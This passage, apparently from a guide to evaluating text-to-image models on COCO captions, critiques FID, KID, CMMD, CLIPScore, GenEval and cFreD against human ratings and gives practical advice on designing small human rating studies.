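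Using a different network may not fix all of FID's problems. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that recognition networks learn to disregard texture and sharpness, because a dog should be recognized as a dog even when its fur is out of focus. On this view, versions of FID that use CLIP or DINO features have the same weakness. The argument is plausible, but recognition networks can't disregard sharpness entirely, since FID rose steadily when Heusel and colleagues blurred their photographs.

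### What the assumption of normal distributions costs

Two very different sets of images can have the same mean and covariance. Suppose the single feature in the earlier example follows a bell curve in the real images, with mean 0 and spread 1. A generator that produced only the values −1 and +1, in equal numbers, would also have mean 0 and spread 1. Its FID would be zero, although it never produced 0, the most common value in the real images.

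Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in *Rethinking FID* (2024). They start with four overlapping clusters that together form a normal distribution, then move the clusters apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the original distribution stays at zero, with or without Chong and Forsyth's correction.

The Inception features of COCO photographs are not normally distributed. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard statistical tests to the features of the usual 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected normality with near certainty. A plot of the features also showed several separate clusters, as one would expect from a network that sorts pictures into classes.

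This shows that the normality assumption is false, but not how much it distorts FID in a COCO test. With 30,000 examples, normality tests can reject the assumption because of quite small departures. The researchers also arranged their moving clusters to produce a misleading score, and a real generator would create such an arrangement only by accident. Their experiments with images are stronger evidence against FID.

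### Jayasumana and colleagues' tests of FID

In the first experiment, the researchers damaged images more subtly than blur or noise would. They used VQGAN, a network that can turn an image into a grid of codes and back again. The images came from Muse, a Google model that fills in many such codes at once and improves them over several rounds. The researchers replaced some of the codes at random and rebuilt the images, which left objects recognisable but visibly damaged. When they replaced each code with a probability of 20%, FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02, an apparent improvement.

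They got the same result with images from Stable Diffusion. When they damaged COCO's own photographs and compared them with the originals, FID again improved over the first few levels of damage. FID is hard to defend on this last result, because the contents of the photographs and their captions were the same throughout.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the models early. Muse's images looked better with each round of refinement, but their FID got worse. Stable Diffusion's FID improved during the early steps, when the images were still full of noise, but got worse over the last two of 100 steps.

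The researchers then asked people to compare the full version of Muse with one they had weakened by cutting its rounds of refinement from 24 to 20 in the first stage and from 8 to 3 in the second. Both versions started from the same random noise, so their images had similar content. For each of about 1,600 prompts from PartiPrompts, three raters compared the two images, and a version won if at least two of them preferred its image.

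| | Full Muse | Weakened Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID extrapolated to unlimited images | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all four scores, so only CMMD matched the raters' judgment. Small samples can't explain FID's error, because extrapolation lowered both versions' scores by almost the same amount, 1.24 and 1.23 points.

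The raters did not judge the images used to compute the scores, which were generated from COCO captions. The weakened version may have done relatively better on COCO's simpler scenes, but a preference of 92.5% makes that unlikely. A more important limit is that the comparison covers only two versions of one model, so it shows that FID can be badly wrong, but not how often.

### KID and CMMD

KID and CMMD both replace the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which doesn't reduce each set of images to a mean and covariance. It relies on a kernel $k$, a formula that gives the similarity of two images from their features. The program averages the similarity over all pairs of real images, over all pairs of generated images, and over all mixed pairs:

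$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg}\, k(\text{real}, \text{real}') + \text{avg}\, k(\text{gen}, \text{gen}') - 2\,\text{avg}\, k(\text{real}, \text{gen})$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, a pair with one image from each set is on average as similar as a pair from within one set, and the result is zero. The program doesn't compare any image with itself, so the estimate is unbiased, which means small samples make it noisier but don't push it up.

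Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. It uses Inception features $x$ and $y$ with the kernel

$$k(x, y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{2048} + 1\right)^3$$

Because the estimate is unbiased, KID can be slightly negative when two sets are nearly alike. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID for microscope images, notes that the cubic kernel compares only the averages, spreads and skewness of the distributions, so KID can be low even when the generated images lack variety. KID also uses the same Inception features as FID. It ranked the two versions of Muse wrongly, and it fell along with FID in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection experiment.

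CMMD, the measure that Jayasumana and colleagues propose, changes both the features and the kernel. It takes its features from the largest version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, against about a million for Inception-v3. The kernel is

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

CMMD is the resulting $\text{MMD}^2$ multiplied by 1,000 for readability. With this kernel, the true distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so MMD rises as the clusters move, while the Fréchet distance stays at zero.

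CMMD rose with every increase in damage in the VQGAN tests and improved with every round of refinement in Muse. But the team that designed CMMD ran these tests, so the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence against FID. CMMD could plausibly also favor generators trained with CLIP's guidance unfairly, just as Projected FastGAN got an undeservedly good FID because an ImageNet network had guided its training.

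### Precision and recall for sets of images

FID combines into one score whether generated images look real and whether they are as varied as real ones, but a tester may want to measure these separately. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed a separate score for each. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version now in common use.

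This version of precision and recall treats each image's features as a point. Each real image is the center of a sphere that extends to its third-nearest real image, and together the spheres mark out the region of real images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region formed in the same way around the generated images. A model that produced the same realistic image of a bus for every caption would have high precision and almost no recall.

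The 2019 paper compared four settings of a face generator. Two of them had almost the same FID, although one produced good faces with limited variety and the other produced varied faces that were nearly all broken. The setting with the best FID produced some visibly distorted faces. FID seemed to weight variety heavily, and Lee and Pak later tested whether that depends on the real images used in the comparison.

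### Better images with a worse FID on COCO

In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (May 2026), Lee and Pak generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing only the number of denoising steps across eight settings from 15 to 50. More steps generally give better images, and scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will prefer, generally rose with the number of steps.

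They repeated the test with six sets of reference images, using each set's own captions or class names as prompts. The last two columns of the table give $R^2$, the share of the variation in FID that a linear fit to precision or recall accounts for.

| Reference images | FID with more steps | $R^2$ with precision | $R^2$ with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | improved | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | improved | 0.951 | 0.001 |
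| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | hardly changed | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet | worsened | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K | worsened | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| COCO | worsened | 0.676 | 0.833 |

On COCO, FID got worse as the images got better, and it tracked recall ($R^2 = 0.833$) more closely than precision ($R^2 = 0.676$). Lee and Pak infer that with a varied reference set, FID mainly rewards coverage of the real images, so it can worsen while individual images improve. Each $R^2$ is based on only eight points, so the gap would not be convincing alone, but recall also had the higher $R^2$ on ImageNet and Flickr30K, which makes the gap more credible.

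To explain the differences between datasets, they measured how tightly the real images cluster in feature space and how many directions they spread over. The first measure accounted for 71% of the differences in how FID responded to extra steps, and the second for 66%. But there are only six datasets, and much of the effect seems to come from the contrast between faces and other images. MJHQ-30K is slightly less clustered than COCO and spreads over almost the same number of directions (1,341 against 1,337), yet its FID hardly changed with extra steps.

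Lee and Pak repeated the analysis with KID and with the Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, but did not test CMMD. In both cases the response to extra steps still depended on the reference dataset, so the problem is not specific to Inception features or to the Fréchet formula.

Two limits matter when applying the result to other models. Lee and Pak measured image quality with ImageReward's predictions rather than human ratings, although they cite earlier work in which extra computation gave visibly sharper images but a worse COCO FID. They also tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may handle some of the six datasets better than others. They acknowledge this second limit and propose repeating the study with other generators.

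A follow-up, *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026), looked for the source of the rise by splitting FID into contributions from different directions in feature space. On COCO, a single direction accounted for 24% of the distance at 50 steps and two-thirds of the increase from 15 to 50 steps. To interpret this direction, Lee and Kim compared it with 24 visual concepts defined by text descriptions in CLIP. The best match was simplicity of composition, which ranges from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. Stable Diffusion's images were simpler than COCO's photographs at every setting, and they became simpler with more steps. The main direction in DINOv2 features had a similar meaning.

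The label is approximate, since simplicity of composition accounted for only about two-fifths of the increase when Lee and Kim measured it directly. But it makes sense, because Lin and colleagues deliberately filled COCO with cluttered scenes. A generator that drifts towards simpler pictures is moving away from COCO, and FID correctly registers the change, but it is a mistake to read that change as a loss of quality. ImageReward may also give higher scores to simple, well-centred pictures, in which case part of the apparent gain in quality would be the same drift. Neither paper tests this.

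### When FID is still useful

People who favor keeping FID usually argue that it takes little compute, detects a loss of variety, and can be used to compare versions of one model under a fixed protocol.

FID takes much less effort than human judgement. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes automatic scores as a reproducible baseline for cases where large human studies are impractical, though it also lists many of the objections to FID. But most of the time in a test goes to generating the images, which can take many hours. Jayasumana and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to compute the Fréchet distance for two sets of 30,000 images and 0.07 seconds for MMD, a trivial difference by comparison. They also found that FID needs more than 20,000 images for a reliable value, while CMMD was consistent with far fewer. A tester who cares only about saving time should therefore choose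 CMMD. FID's remaining advantage is that so many papers report it, though this helps only where the protocols match.

The argument about variety has better support. FID rises when generated images are too much alike, but a score that rates images one at a time can't detect that a model keeps drawing the same excellent bus. FID's link with recall on COCO also supports the argument, and Lee and Kim found that Stable Diffusion's images covered a narrower range of lighting and of indoor and outdoor settings than COCO's photographs.

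FID can still miss a loss of variety if the real images are all similar. The 2019 precision and recall paper found that a GAN called BigGAN left out much of the variation among ImageNet's pictures of lemons and broccoli but had a good FID on both. Recall measures variety more directly and needs no additional images, so there is little reason to report FID without it.

Researchers rely most on the third argument, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2022) conclude that a high FID is a fairly reliable sign of failed training, that FID is dependable for following a training run, and that gains from small changes to one model usually correspond to visible improvements. For part of this, they cite the experience of people who had trained over 10,000 generative models, not a controlled test. Parti's FID fell steadily as Yu and colleagues enlarged the model, which is consistent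 with Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' view.

However, FID can also be wrong when comparing versions of one model under a fixed protocol. It ranked the two versions of Muse in the wrong order, and it got worse as Stable Diffusion's images improved across eight settings. In both cases, the researchers changed only how an already trained model generates images. Lee and Kim describe the same pattern for stronger guidance, which raises ImageReward scores but worsens COCO FID.

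FID is therefore probably safer for comparing stages of a training run, with the same generation settings each time, than for choosing the number of sampling steps or the guidance strength. No study here tests that distinction directly. To choose settings, a tester should also use precision, recall and CMMD, and look at a random sample of images whenever the scores disagree.

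## Measuring the match to the caption, and checking scores against people

FID, KID, CMMD, precision and recall all compare one set of images with another, without using the captions. If a model drew good elephants for the captions about buses and good buses for the captions about elephants, these scores would hardly change. A tester therefore also needs a score that compares each image with its caption. Both kinds of score need checking against human judgement.

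### CLIPScore

The usual choice is CLIPScore, which Jack Hessel and colleagues proposed in 2021 for rating captions of existing images. Researchers soon used it in the other direction, to rate images made from captions. CLIP turns the image into one list of features, $v$, and the caption into another, $c$. The score depends on the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(v, c),\, 0), \qquad \cos(v, c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

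Real feature lists have hundreds of numbers, but suppose the image's features are just (1, 2, 2) and the caption's are (3, 0, 0). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 3. Each list has a length of 3 (the square root of the sum of its squares), so the cosine is 3/(3 × 3), or 0.33, and the CLIPScore is 0.83.

Even good matches have low cosines. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023), COCO's own photographs and captions average a CLIPScore of 0.76, or a cosine of about 0.30. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 only to spread the scores over a more convenient range. Some papers multiply it by 100 instead, so a CLIPScore of 0.78 is 31.2 on their scale.

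The score also depends on which version of CLIP computes it, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Hessel's team used a small early version, ViT-B/32. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tried several versions and chose a larger one, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, because it agreed best with human raters. The choice of version could also favour some generators. Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same OpenCLIP network to process its prompts, but *GenEval* didn't test whether this raised its CLIPScore.

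There is better evidence that CLIPScore favours generators trained against CLIP. LAFITE, a GAN from 2022, learned partly by increasing the CLIP similarity between its images and their captions. In Otani and colleagues' test on COCO captions, it had a CLIPScore of 0.82, well above the real photographs' 0.76. But when human raters judged how well the images matched the captions, they gave LAFITE 3.73 out of 5 and the photographs 4.78. For the caption "A black cat sitting under a park bench", LAFITE's image had a CLIPScore of 0.99 and the photograph 0.79. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did not train this way, also scored slightly higher than the photographs, at 0.78. By 2023, CLIPScore was therefore already of little use for separating good generators from perfect ones.

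CLIPScore is weakest on captions whose meaning depends on numbers or word order. "Some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" contain the same words, and a network can match most photographs to their captions without telling such pairs apart. Ghosh and colleagues compared CLIPScore with human judgements of 1,200 images, using the cutoff score that worked best for each type of prompt. CLIPScore did well on prompts that named one object or one colour. GenEval, the team's own test, agreed with people more than CLIPScore did on counting, by 22 percentage points, and clearly more on position.

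### Looking for the named objects

GenEval is one of several tests that use an object detector, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture. COCO suits this approach because most detectors are trained on its labels. Tobias Hinz, Stefan Heinrich and Stefan Wermter proposed an early example, Semantic Object Accuracy, in 2020. It takes COCO captions that mention a given object, such as a car, and measures how often a detector finds one in the generated images. It doesn't check how many there are, so an image with one car and an image with three both pass, regardless of the number in the caption.

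Ghosh and colleagues replaced the captions with 553 simple prompts, such as "a photo of a blue cow", so that a program could check numbers, colours and positions too. The object names come from COCO's 80 categories. The table gives the share of images from two models of the time that passed.

| What the prompt specifies | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| one object | 80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
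| two objects | 99 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 2, 3 or 4 of one object | 80 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| one object and its colour | 94 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| two objects and their positions | 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| two objects, each with its own colour | 100 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| average of the six | | 0.43 | 0.61 |

For each image, a detector called Mask2Former, trained on COCO, outlines the objects it recognises. The program keeps those detected with a confidence of at least 0.3, or 0.9 for counting, because the detector reports too many copies at the lower threshold. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, makes the background grey and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour name. To check positions, it compares the centres of the two objects. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, and the model's score is the average over four images per prompt.

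GenEval agreed with the human raters on 83% of images, while two raters agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore agreed with the raters on 80%, so it was only slightly worse than GenEval overall, though it was much worse on counting. GenEval also records why an image failed, such as a missing object or a wrong colour. But its detector made mistakes with overlapping objects, clip art and objects with holes, where the background shows through and interferes with the colour check. The detector also can't check anything outside COCO's categories, so it can count people but not their fingers.

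### GenEval's errors on newer models

By 2025, GenEval was one of the most common tests of image generators, and developers often announced gains of two or three points. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether GenEval's scores were still right by having three people judge whether each image from eight models matched its prompt. Including repeat tests for six of the models, the study collected 23,226 judgements, and all three raters agreed on 85% of the images.

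| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

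GenEval ranked Gemini below Bagel, although people found Gemini's images correct more often. The repeat tests used longer prompts rewritten by a language model, a step many current systems perform automatically. With the rewritten prompts, the last four models in the table scored between 94.8% and 96.7% with human raters, so they had almost no room left to improve on this test. GenEval scored the same four between 79.6% and 87.2%, which made that room look larger than it was.

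Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to a change in the images. The detector and CLIP learned from older pictures, and new generators produce pictures unlike them. That may be part of it, but there is a simpler cause. Suppose the program misjudges 15% of all images, right and wrong alike, which is close to its 17% disagreement with people in 2023. A model that gets 42.5% of images right would then score

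$$0.85 \times 42.5 + 0.15 \times 57.5 = 44.8$$

which is exactly what GenEval reported for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A model that gets 93.1% right would score 80.2, because there are hardly any wrong images left for the program to pass by mistake. A constant error rate would thus account for about 13 of Gemini's missing 17.7 points. An automatic judge can look accurate while models are mediocre and become misleading as they improve, even if the judge itself gets no worse.

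Two other papers report the same fault. *Echo-4o* (2025) reports that the detector often rejects correct pictures for the prompt "green hotdog" because it associates hot dogs with other colours. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on improving images during generation, had the language model GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of its images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 (84%) correct. No human checked these verdicts, and the audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't measure how often GenEval accepts wrong ones.

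Researchers still use the original GenEval test. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) reports GenEval with its official detector, as do many papers that also report COCO FID. GenEval can still show that a small or experimental model has improved from 0.45 to 0.60. Above roughly 0.8, a gain of 0.02 may only mean that the objects in a model's pictures have become easier for a COCO-trained detector to identify.

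### Asking questions about the image

TIFA, which appeared in the same year as GenEval, uses questions about the image instead of a detector with a fixed list of objects. A language model turns the prompt into simple questions. For the caption about the black cat, these might be whether there is a cat, what colour it is and whether it is under a bench. A second model, trained to answer questions about pictures, answers them using the generated image, and the score is the share of answers that fit the caption. The method works for any caption, including COCO's, but its accuracy depends on both models.

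Most of GenEval's successors work on this principle or have a large model judge the whole image. *Echo-4o* introduces a replacement, GenEval++, in which GPT-4.1 judges images generated from 280 harder prompts. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, such as "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". It uses 40 objects, only half of them from COCO, and counts of up to seven. Each prompt contains three to ten elements (objects, numbers, attributes and relations), and an image must match all of them.

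Human raters judged half of GenEval 2's images. The best models got 85.3% of individual elements right, but no model got more than 35.8% of whole prompts right. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts would be entirely right, which is close to the 35.8% maximum. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from asking for many things at once, although the raters also found particular weaknesses in counting, spatial relations and actions such as chasing. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *FineGRAIN* that models that produce impressive pictures often get the number or colour of objects wrong. COCO captions rarely include that many exact details, which is one reason they are easy for current models.

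GenEval 2 includes Soft-TIFA, a version of TIFA that uses a separate question for each element of the prompt and combines the answers. Kamath and colleagues compared it with other automatic scoring methods by how often each gave a correct image a higher score than an incorrect one. Soft-TIFA did so 94.5% of the time, VQAScore, which uses a single question for the whole prompt, 92.4%, and TIFA 91.6%. The differences are small, and the team tested its method on prompts written to suit it. They also expect Soft-TIFA to stay accurate for longer, because simple questions are less sensitive to changes in image style. That is plausible, but only later audits can confirm it.

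### Human ratings of COCO images in 2023

Before 2023, few developers had checked their scores against people's ratings in a way that others could repeat. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image models and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Of the other 20, only four said how many people had rated each image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

Their own study used 1,000 COCO captions. Four models each generated one image per caption, and three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each generated image and each original photograph. The workers scored fidelity (whether the picture looked like a real photograph) and alignment (whether it matched the caption) on a five-point scale. The study collected 15,000 ratings from 148 people in 30 hours.

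| | Fidelity | FID | Alignment | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.49 | | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE (small public version) | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |

FID ranked CogView2 first and GLIDE last, while the raters ranked CogView2 third for fidelity and GLIDE second. FID ordered three of the six pairs of models as the raters did, no better than chance. Four models are too few to judge FID in general, but their fidelity ratings were far enough apart that a useful measure should have done better.

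Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, ran a much wider comparison, known as HEIM, of 26 models on 12 aspects of their output, from realism to bias. Several sets of prompts were based on COCO captions. At least five people rated each image, at a total cost of $13,434. On a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, the correlation between automatic and human scores across the models was 0.42 for CLIPScore and alignment, 0.59 for FID and realism, and 0.39 for an automatic aesthetics score and human ratings of beauty.

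The 0.59 for FID is higher than one would expect from Otani and colleagues' results, perhaps because of the models HEIM included. Several were versions of Stable Diffusion tuned on artwork, such as Openjourney. Their pictures look less like photographs to people and also have different features from COCO's photographs, which FID can detect. But developers usually want to compare models that all aim at realism.

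Two other reports from 2023 found that COCO FID could rank models contrary to people's preferences. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Yuval Kirstain and colleagues collected choices between pairs of images from users of a web application, and ranking models by COCO FID nearly reversed the users' order. The developers of Stable Diffusion XL reported in an appendix that people preferred their new model to its predecessors although its COCO FID was worse. These studies show that the problem existed when FID was the leading score, but the models they tested are now old, and newer evidence is needed to tell how large the problem is for current generators.

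### cFreD and a test with nine newer models

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent comparison on COCO captions. It proposes a score, cFreD, that measures realism and the match to the caption together. The paper first considers a dataset of two pictures, a cat and a dog. If a model draws a perfect dog for the cat caption and a perfect cat for the dog caption, its FID is close to zero because the set of images is still right.

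Where FID compares the overall distributions, cFreD compares the distributions expected for each caption and averages the distances. With a single image feature and a single text feature, the formula reduces to

$$\text{cFreD} = (\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + \frac{(c_{\text{real}} - c_{\text{gen}})^2}{s_{\text{text}}^2} + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the image feature, $s_{\text{text}}$ is the spread of the text feature, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the image feature that remains once the caption is known. The covariance $c$ between the two features measures whether they rise and fall together.

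In the example, let both features be −1 for a cat and +1 for a dog. The real pictures match their captions, so $c$ is 1. The confused model draws the opposite animal, so its $c$ is −1. Both means are 0, and the caption fully determines the picture's feature in each case. cFreD is therefore $(1 - (-1))^2 / 1 = 4$, while FID is 0.

The full version takes image features from DINOv2 and text features from a model related to CLIP. Like FID, it assumes the features follow normal distributions. It also needs a real image for every prompt, which COCO supplies but most newer prompt sets do not.

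Koo and colleagues generated images for 1,000 COCO captions with nine models and compared several scores with the models' Elo ratings, which a public arena calculates from its users' votes. The last column shows how many of the 36 pairs of models are in the same order by each score as by Elo rating.

| Score | Type | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| FID | compares sets of images | 42% |
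| CLIPScore | compares image and caption | 47% |
| CMMD | compares sets of images | 31% |
| cFreD | compares images and captions jointly | 67% |
| ImageReward | trained on human preferences | 81% |
| HPSv2 | trained on human preferences | 81% |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best FID score but ranked seventh of nine with users, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had the best CMMD score, ranked last. FLUX.1-dev, the users' favourite, was fifth by FID and eighth by CMMD. CMMD had done much better than FID in Jayasumana and colleagues' experiments, but those compared damaged or unfinished images with better ones from the same model, which is easier than ranking nine finished models.

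The comparison puts these scores at some disadvantage, though, because arena users voted on images for other prompts and may prefer striking pictures to ones that resemble ordinary Flickr photographs. Each score also came from only 1,000 images per model, while Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID needs more than 20,000 to be reliable. Even so, a tester who wants to know which model people will like should not rely on COCO FID or CMMD.

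cFreD did better, but the evidence for it is modest. The paper gives its correlation with the Elo ratings on COCO as 0.33 and calls this strong. The table labels the figure as a squared correlation, and recalculating it from the printed scores gives 0.57 in the right direction, against 0.29 in the wrong direction for FID. With nine models, a correlation of 0.57 could still be chance. The researchers had also tried 43 image networks with 43 text networks before choosing one combination. The supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* shows correlations on COCO from about 0 to 0.3 across these combinations, so a tester who picked different networks might have found no relationship.

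cFreD's results on two other sets of prompts look far better, with figures of 0.97 on HPDv2 and 0.73 on PartiPrompts, but both tests favour it. For each prompt, Koo and colleagues used the image that people had liked best as the reference. A popular model therefore supplied many of the reference images and was bound to be close to them. FID benefited in the same way and ordered 87% of pairs correctly on HPDv2, twice its rate on COCO, where the references were photographs. PartiPrompts also involved only four models.

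The human ranking on HPDv2 is also odd. It puts GLIDE above COCO's real photographs, and VQGAN+CLIP, an early method, far above Stable Diffusion 2.0. In Otani and colleagues' study, raters clearly preferred an older version of Stable Diffusion to GLIDE on both questions. Different model versions or mislabelled rows might explain the ranking, but until someone explains it, the 0.97 deserves little weight.

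Combining FID and CLIPScore doesn't solve the problem either. Koo and colleagues found the weights that worked best on COCO, and the weighted sum put 60% of pairs there in the right order. With the same weights, it ordered only 30% correctly on HPDv2.

The scores trained on human preferences did best on COCO, and they are the better choice for a quick ranking by likely popularity. But HPSv2 learned partly from images made for COCO captions, and both scores learned from particular people's choices among images from older generators. They could lose accuracy on new models, much as GenEval did. Kamath and colleagues' audit is the strongest human evidence on recent models, but it used GenEval's prompts, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025. To evaluate a new generator on COCO captions, testers will probably have to ask people directly.

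### Running a small human check

A useful check needs a few hundred captions, two questions and at least three raters for some of the images. The tester draws the captions at random from those used for the automatic scores, and includes the original photographs among the images without telling the raters which they are.

#### The questions

The wording of questions and answers greatly affects how much raters agree. In a pilot with 200 images, Otani and colleagues first asked raters to judge "the quality of the image" from very poor to very good. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.18 for this question and 0.07 for the one about the match to the caption. They then asked "Does the image look like an AI-generated photo or a real photo?" instead and gave every answer a concrete label,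 such as "Has a few minor discrepancies" for the match to the caption. Alpha rose to 0.39 for the new question and 0.26 for the match to the caption.

HEIM asked different raters the same two questions. They gave COCO photographs an average of 4.48 for realism, almost identical to the 4.49 in Otani and colleagues' main study. A tester who uses this wording can therefore expect the photographs to average about 4.5. A much lower or higher average suggests a problem with the raters or with how the images are displayed.

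Current models may match COCO captions too well for the second question to separate them. In 2022, Google's Imagen already scored within half a point of the real photographs on a 100-point scale. Yes-or-no questions about each element of the caption give more detail, and raters agree on the answers more easily. In a pilot of 200 images for GenEval 2, three raters gave identical answers 91% of the time. If the only aim is to choose between two versions of a model, showing raters their images side by side is simpler still. This shows which version is better, but not whether either is good, and the result can't be compared with those of other studies.

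#### How many captions and raters

Otani and colleagues recommend more than 100 captions in one part of their paper and more than 500 in another. The number needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. In their COCO results, ratings of one model's images had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so with 100 captions the difference between two models' averages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 points. The margin falls to 0.20 with 200 captions and 0.12 with 500. 100 captions would therefore be enough to detect the 0.53-point gap in fidelity between Stable Diffusion and GLIDE, but detecting a gap of 0.15 would take about 350.

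Individual raters also differ. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images and drew small samples from them. In some samples, Stable Diffusion scored better than real photographs at matching the caption. Averaging over more raters or more captions reduces this noise, and extra captions usually help more for the same money. A sensible compromise is to have three people rate the images for the first 100 or so captions, to measure agreement, and fewer people rate the rest. The GenEval 2 team similarly used one rater per image after its pilot.

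An alpha of 0.4 to 0.5 is a realistic level of rater agreement for COCO captions, since the main study reached 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment. The same method gave only 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench's harder prompts. This may be more because the prompts were confusing and the images failed badly than because the raters were careless.

The cost is small. Rating two models and the photographs on 200 captions, with three raters for each image, takes 1,800 ratings. Otani and colleagues paid 5 cents for each pair of answers, which worked out at about $10 an hour. At that rate the ratings would cost $90 before the platform's fees, or $144 at HEIM's target of $16 an hour.

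#### Choosing the raters

Some people rush through tasks. In Otani and colleagues' pilot, workers selected only for a long record of approved tasks spent 12 seconds per image and had an alpha of about 0.1. They also rated the generated images as far more realistic than other groups did, at 3.81 against roughly 2.7. Workers with "Masters" status, which Amazon grants for good performance, spent 25 seconds per image and had an alpha of 0.53 for fidelity.

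The pilot also tried a stricter filter, a short test that admitted only native English speakers. It improved agreement on the captions but left too few workers, so the researchers dropped it. The supplement to *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* reports that the main COCO study required only Masters status, a minimum age of 18 and consent to see potentially offensive content. HEIM set the same conditions. Raters still need good English to judge English captions, so a brief comprehension test is worth including. A limit on images per person, 250 in the main study, prevents a few people from deciding the result.

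The tester should publish the questions, the number of captions and raters, the conditions for taking part, the pay, the level of agreement and, ideally, where the raters live. Neither study's entry conditions controlled the raters' location. Location filters on Mechanical Turk are unreliable because workers can disguise their location with a VPN.

Where raters live hardly matters for checking many COCO captions, since almost anyone can see whether a cat is under a bench, but it matters more for judging realism. Raters in the United States can say whether a kitchen looks real to them, but they may not notice that a street meant to be in Lagos has the wrong buses, or that a wedding in Jakarta mixes clothes from different traditions. They might also mistake an accurate picture of an unfamiliar place for a faulty one. A high rating from them means the image fits what they know. If the prompts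 name or imply a particular place, the tester needs raters who know it and should report their ratings separately, because an average over all raters could hide the disagreement.

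## Subjects and kinds of prompt that COCO leaves out

Every prompt in a COCO test describes an ordinary photograph, usually of common objects. Neither human ratings nor automatic scores from such a test measure how well a model makes other images people want, such as posters with writing on them, paintings, and pictures of famous places or things that don't exist.

### How the collection rules narrowed the prompts

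Lin and colleagues searched Flickr for a fixed list of objects and left out any they couldn't find many photographs of. Their 272 candidates included dinosaurs, robots and jetpacks, but these ranked near the bottom in the co-authors' vote and didn't reach the final list. Captions may still mention things outside the list, because a photograph found by searching for a dog and a car also shows other things. A toy dinosaur could appear on a child's bed, for example, but nothing in the search made that likely.

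The COCO team also removed most pictures of a single, centred object. The dataset therefore has few prompts for a plain portrait or product shot, although these are useful and make an easy first test of a model.

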